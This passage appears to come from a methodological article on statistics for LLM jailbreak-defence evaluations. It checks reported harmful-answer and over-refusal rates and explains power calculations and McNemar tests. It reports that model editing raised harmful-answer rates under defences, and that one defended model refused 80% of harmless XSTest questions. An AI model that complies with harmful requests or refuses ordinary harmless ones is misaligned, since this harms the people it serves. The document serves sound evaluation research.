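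Some of the AdvBench rates that Banerjee and colleagues report also don't match their stated sample size. They write that they used about 200 questions, so the lowest possible rate above zero would be about 0.5%. Yet on the edited model they report 0.38% for guided decoding and 0.18% for Self-CD. Most of their AdvBench rates fit 260 or 520 questions instead.

The thesis also reports scores on OKTest, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, that are hard to interpret. Llama-2 scores 0.14 with no defence and 0.10 with SafeDecoding. If the score is the share of questions refused, SafeDecoding made the model refuse slightly less often on OKTest, although the model refused 80% of harmless questions on XSTest with the same defence. If the score is the share answered, the undefended model refused 86% of questions on OKTest but only 18% on XSTest.

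Small slips are common in papers with dozens of tables, and none of these suggests that the main results are wrong. Readers could resolve them in minutes if researchers published the label for every answer, as Zhou and colleagues did.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose researchers want to detect the effect of editing on SafeInfer with instruction prompts, where the rate rose from 16.57% to 23.71%. If they use different questions before and after the edit, the number they need in each setting is

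n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. This requires about 490 questions per setting, or about 1,840 to detect a rise half as large.

Testing the original and edited models on the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed. McNemar's test suits this design. It uses only the questions whose answers changed label, counting those that went from safe to harmful (b) and those that went from harmful to safe (c). If the edit had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely.

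For example, GPT-4o-mini's split of 24 to two on Chinese translations would occur by chance about once in 95,000 times. Zhou and colleagues ran 20 such tests, which makes a false positive more likely, so they used the Holm correction. It multiplies the smallest probability by 20, the next smallest by 19, and so on. The GPT-4o-mini result remains statistically significant by a wide margin after this correction.

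The number of questions for a paired test depends on d, the share of questions whose label changes in either direction:

n = 7.85 × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference between the two rates, 7.14 points in the SafeInfer example. If 15% of labels changed, about 220 questions would be enough. If every change went in the same direction, about 100 would be enough. If the labels before and after the edit were unrelated, about 32% of them would change, and pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed.

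Banerjee and colleagues do not publish b and c, but the totals limit their possible values, assuming the same 700 questions were used in both settings. SafeInfer gave 116 harmful answers to instruction prompts before the edit and 166 after. The evidence for an effect is weakest if no question got a harmful answer both times, which would make b 166 and c 116. Even then, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in 300 times, so the loss after editing is hard to attribute to chance, whatever the overlap.

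On the edited model, SafeInfer allowed 166 harmful answers and SafeDecoding allowed 171. This lead is not convincing, however much the two sets of harmful answers overlap. Even in the best case for SafeInfer, where the two defences differed on only five questions and SafeInfer did better on all of them, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in 16.

### What to report

A defence's results should appear in one table with every setting, including untested ones. The table below does this for SafeInfer on Llama-2, using TechHazardQA for harmful requests and XSTest for harmless ones. The brackets give 95% Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual formula when rates are close to zero. The interval for harmless requests assumes about 230 answers.

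| Setting | Harmful-response rate, % | Harmless requests refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, unedited | 6.1 (4.6–8.2) | 20.1 (15–26) |
| Instruction, unedited | 16.6 (14.0–19.5) | No result |
| Step-by-step, unedited | 14.9 (12.4–17.7) | No result |
| Direct, edited | 6.3 (4.7–8.3) | No result |
| Instruction, edited | 23.7 (20.7–27.0) | No result |
| Step-by-step, edited | No result | No result |
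| Worst setting | At least 23.7 | Unknown |

Half of the 12 results are missing, including every refusal rate for harmless instruction prompts. A full report would also include the same table for the undefended model and the share of questions that got a harmful answer in at least one prompt form.
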